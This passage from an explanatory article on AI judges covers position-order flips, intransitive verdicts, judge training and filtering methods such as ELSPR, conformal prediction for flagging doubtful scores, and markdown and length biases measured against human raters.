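The reduction of 44% to 65% also depends on the baseline. Without either aid, judging the criteria separately usually produced more disagreement than asking for one overall winner. Compared with the overall-winner prompt, the combined method reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings and increased it by 29% in the eighth, although the two prompts ask different questions.

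Many of the consistent verdicts were also ties. With both aids, judges called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of pairs, and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries first, the same summary won both times on 8.9% of pairs and the same position won both times on 9.3%. So when this judge named a winner in both orders, it chose the same summary about half the time, as expected by chance.

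Apart from any effect on coherence, a better prompt can make a judge more accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) combined a five-criterion rubric with step-by-step reasoning, asked about each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. On 400 human-labelled pairs from MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. The human labels include ties, so part of the improvement may come from recording more ties. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, although it increased contradictions in another study that used different judges.

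### Training the judge

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Feng and colleagues compared six such judges with the general models they were built from. The table gives their instability on Sage's hard set and the excess that order flips can't explain.

| Trained judge | Instability | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | 0.687 → 0.490 | 0.91 → 0.40 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 0.687 → 0.757 | 0.91 → 0.12 |
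| M-Prometheus-7B | 0.815 → 0.528 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 0.815 → 0.643 | 0.21 → 0.65 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 0.765 → 0.592 | 0.09 → 0.63 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.573 → 0.440 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

Training reduced order flips for five of the six judges. JudgeLRM-3B got worse, and Feng and colleagues suspect that it learned biases from its training data that the larger version did not learn. The excess rose for three judges and fell for three, so these results do not show that training reduces contradictions between pairs. Specialised training also did not make up for a weaker starting point. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, had an instability of 0.388 on the same set, lower than any of the six trained judges.

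These judges learned from ordinary preference data, which can itself contain cycles. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, removed contradictory verdicts before training. Their method works as follows:

1. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compares answers from 14 models to each question, taking every pair in both orders.
2. If the same answer wins both times, the method draws an arrow from the loser to the winner. If the verdict flips, it draws arrows in both directions, which represent a tie.
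3. It looks for groups in which the arrows lead from every answer to every other. Any cycle lies within such a group.
4. Within each group, it counts the arrows pointing to each answer and ranks the answers by that count, with equal counts treated as ties.
5. It deletes every verdict that disagrees with the resulting order, which leaves about 80% of the data.

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining verdicts and tested it on answers from seven other models. With the filtered data, their measure of non-transitivity fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

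Those percentages give the share of answers that belong to a contradictory group, not the rate of cycles. A few ties can put every answer in such a group. If a judge ranks seven answers correctly except that it ties each one with its neighbours, all seven form one contradictory group and the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples are contradictory and none is a strict cycle.

The filter reduces order flips in the training data as well as cycles. Qwen2.5-Max always picks a winner, so when the method classifies a pair as tied, it deletes both verdicts on that pair. The improvement may therefore come partly from weaker position bias.

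### Knowing when not to trust a score

An evaluator can also leave the judge as it is and send doubtful cases to people. Gupta and Kumar do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single score with a set of plausible ones. It requires some examples that both the judge and people have scored. With n examples, the evaluator sorts the judge's errors by size and takes the one at position

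⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set contains every score within that distance of the judge's own.

Suppose a judge has scored 19 summaries from 1 to 5. It matched the human score on 10, was off by one point on 8, and was off by two on 1. For a failure rate of 10%, we use the 18th smallest error, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. That error is one point. If the judge gives a new summary a 4, the prediction set is 3, 4 and 5. If it gives a 5, the set is 4 and 5.

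If new cases resemble the examples, the set will contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average. Gupta and Kumar confirmed this for four judges and four criteria on summaries from SummEval. But a set of all five possible scores gives the evaluator no information, because it always contains the human score. At the 90% level, the sets averaged about 3 scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and between 4.5 and 5 for fluency and consistency.

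They suggest accepting a score if its set has at most two members and considering human review if it has all five. On fluency, nearly every score would go to a person. But a judge with wide sets may still be able to tell answers apart. If a judge always scored two points below people, its sets would extend two points in each direction, even though adding two points to every score would make it exactly right.

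Gupta and Kumar also present the width of a set as a sign of how hard a particular summary is to judge. Across all judges and criteria, width correlated at 0.58 with the judge's error. Within single criteria, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34, so much of the overall figure reflects differences between criteria.

Under this formula, once the evaluator has fixed the allowed distance, a set's width depends only on the judge's score. Widths differ because sets near the ends of the scale are cut short. In the example, every summary scored 5 gets a set of two and every summary scored 3 gets a set of three, however difficult the summary. Different judges tended to give wide sets to the same summaries, but perhaps only because they gave those summaries similar scores. The sets could be more informative if they used a measure of the judge's uncertainty about each summary, such as the spread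 of the probabilities it assigns to the scores.

### Coherent but biased

Consistent biases can remain after all of these changes. Soumik measured two of them with pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call equal. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was expanded to about 2.8 times the length of the other. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

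| Judge | Markdown | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. Soumik therefore had two people judge 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is imprecise because the sample is so small, but most of these models exceed it by a wide margin.

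Position bias was at most 0.04 in the same study, but it was measured with two identical answers. A judge can easily recognise that identical answers are equal, so the result is weak evidence about position bias when the answers are close in quality but different.

Like the length bias discussed earlier, a preference for markdown need not cause contradictions. Suppose three answers deserve 3, 2 and 1 points, only the last uses markdown, and the judge adds 2.5 points for formatting. It scores them 3, 2 and 3.5, which puts the worst answer first. Its ranking stays the same when the order of presentation is swapped, and its scores agree with its choices. Summing probabilities over both orders doesn't remove the bonus, and ELSPR would have nothing to delete.

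Comparing the judge with people can reveal the problem. A calibration check would show that the judge is wrong too often when it confidently prefers markdown, and its conformal prediction sets would widen if the bonus often pushed its scores away from human ones. Neither check will detect the bias if people share it. Evaluators can also convert all answers to the same format before judging, an option Soumik raises for benchmarks, but this also removes formatting that helps readers.
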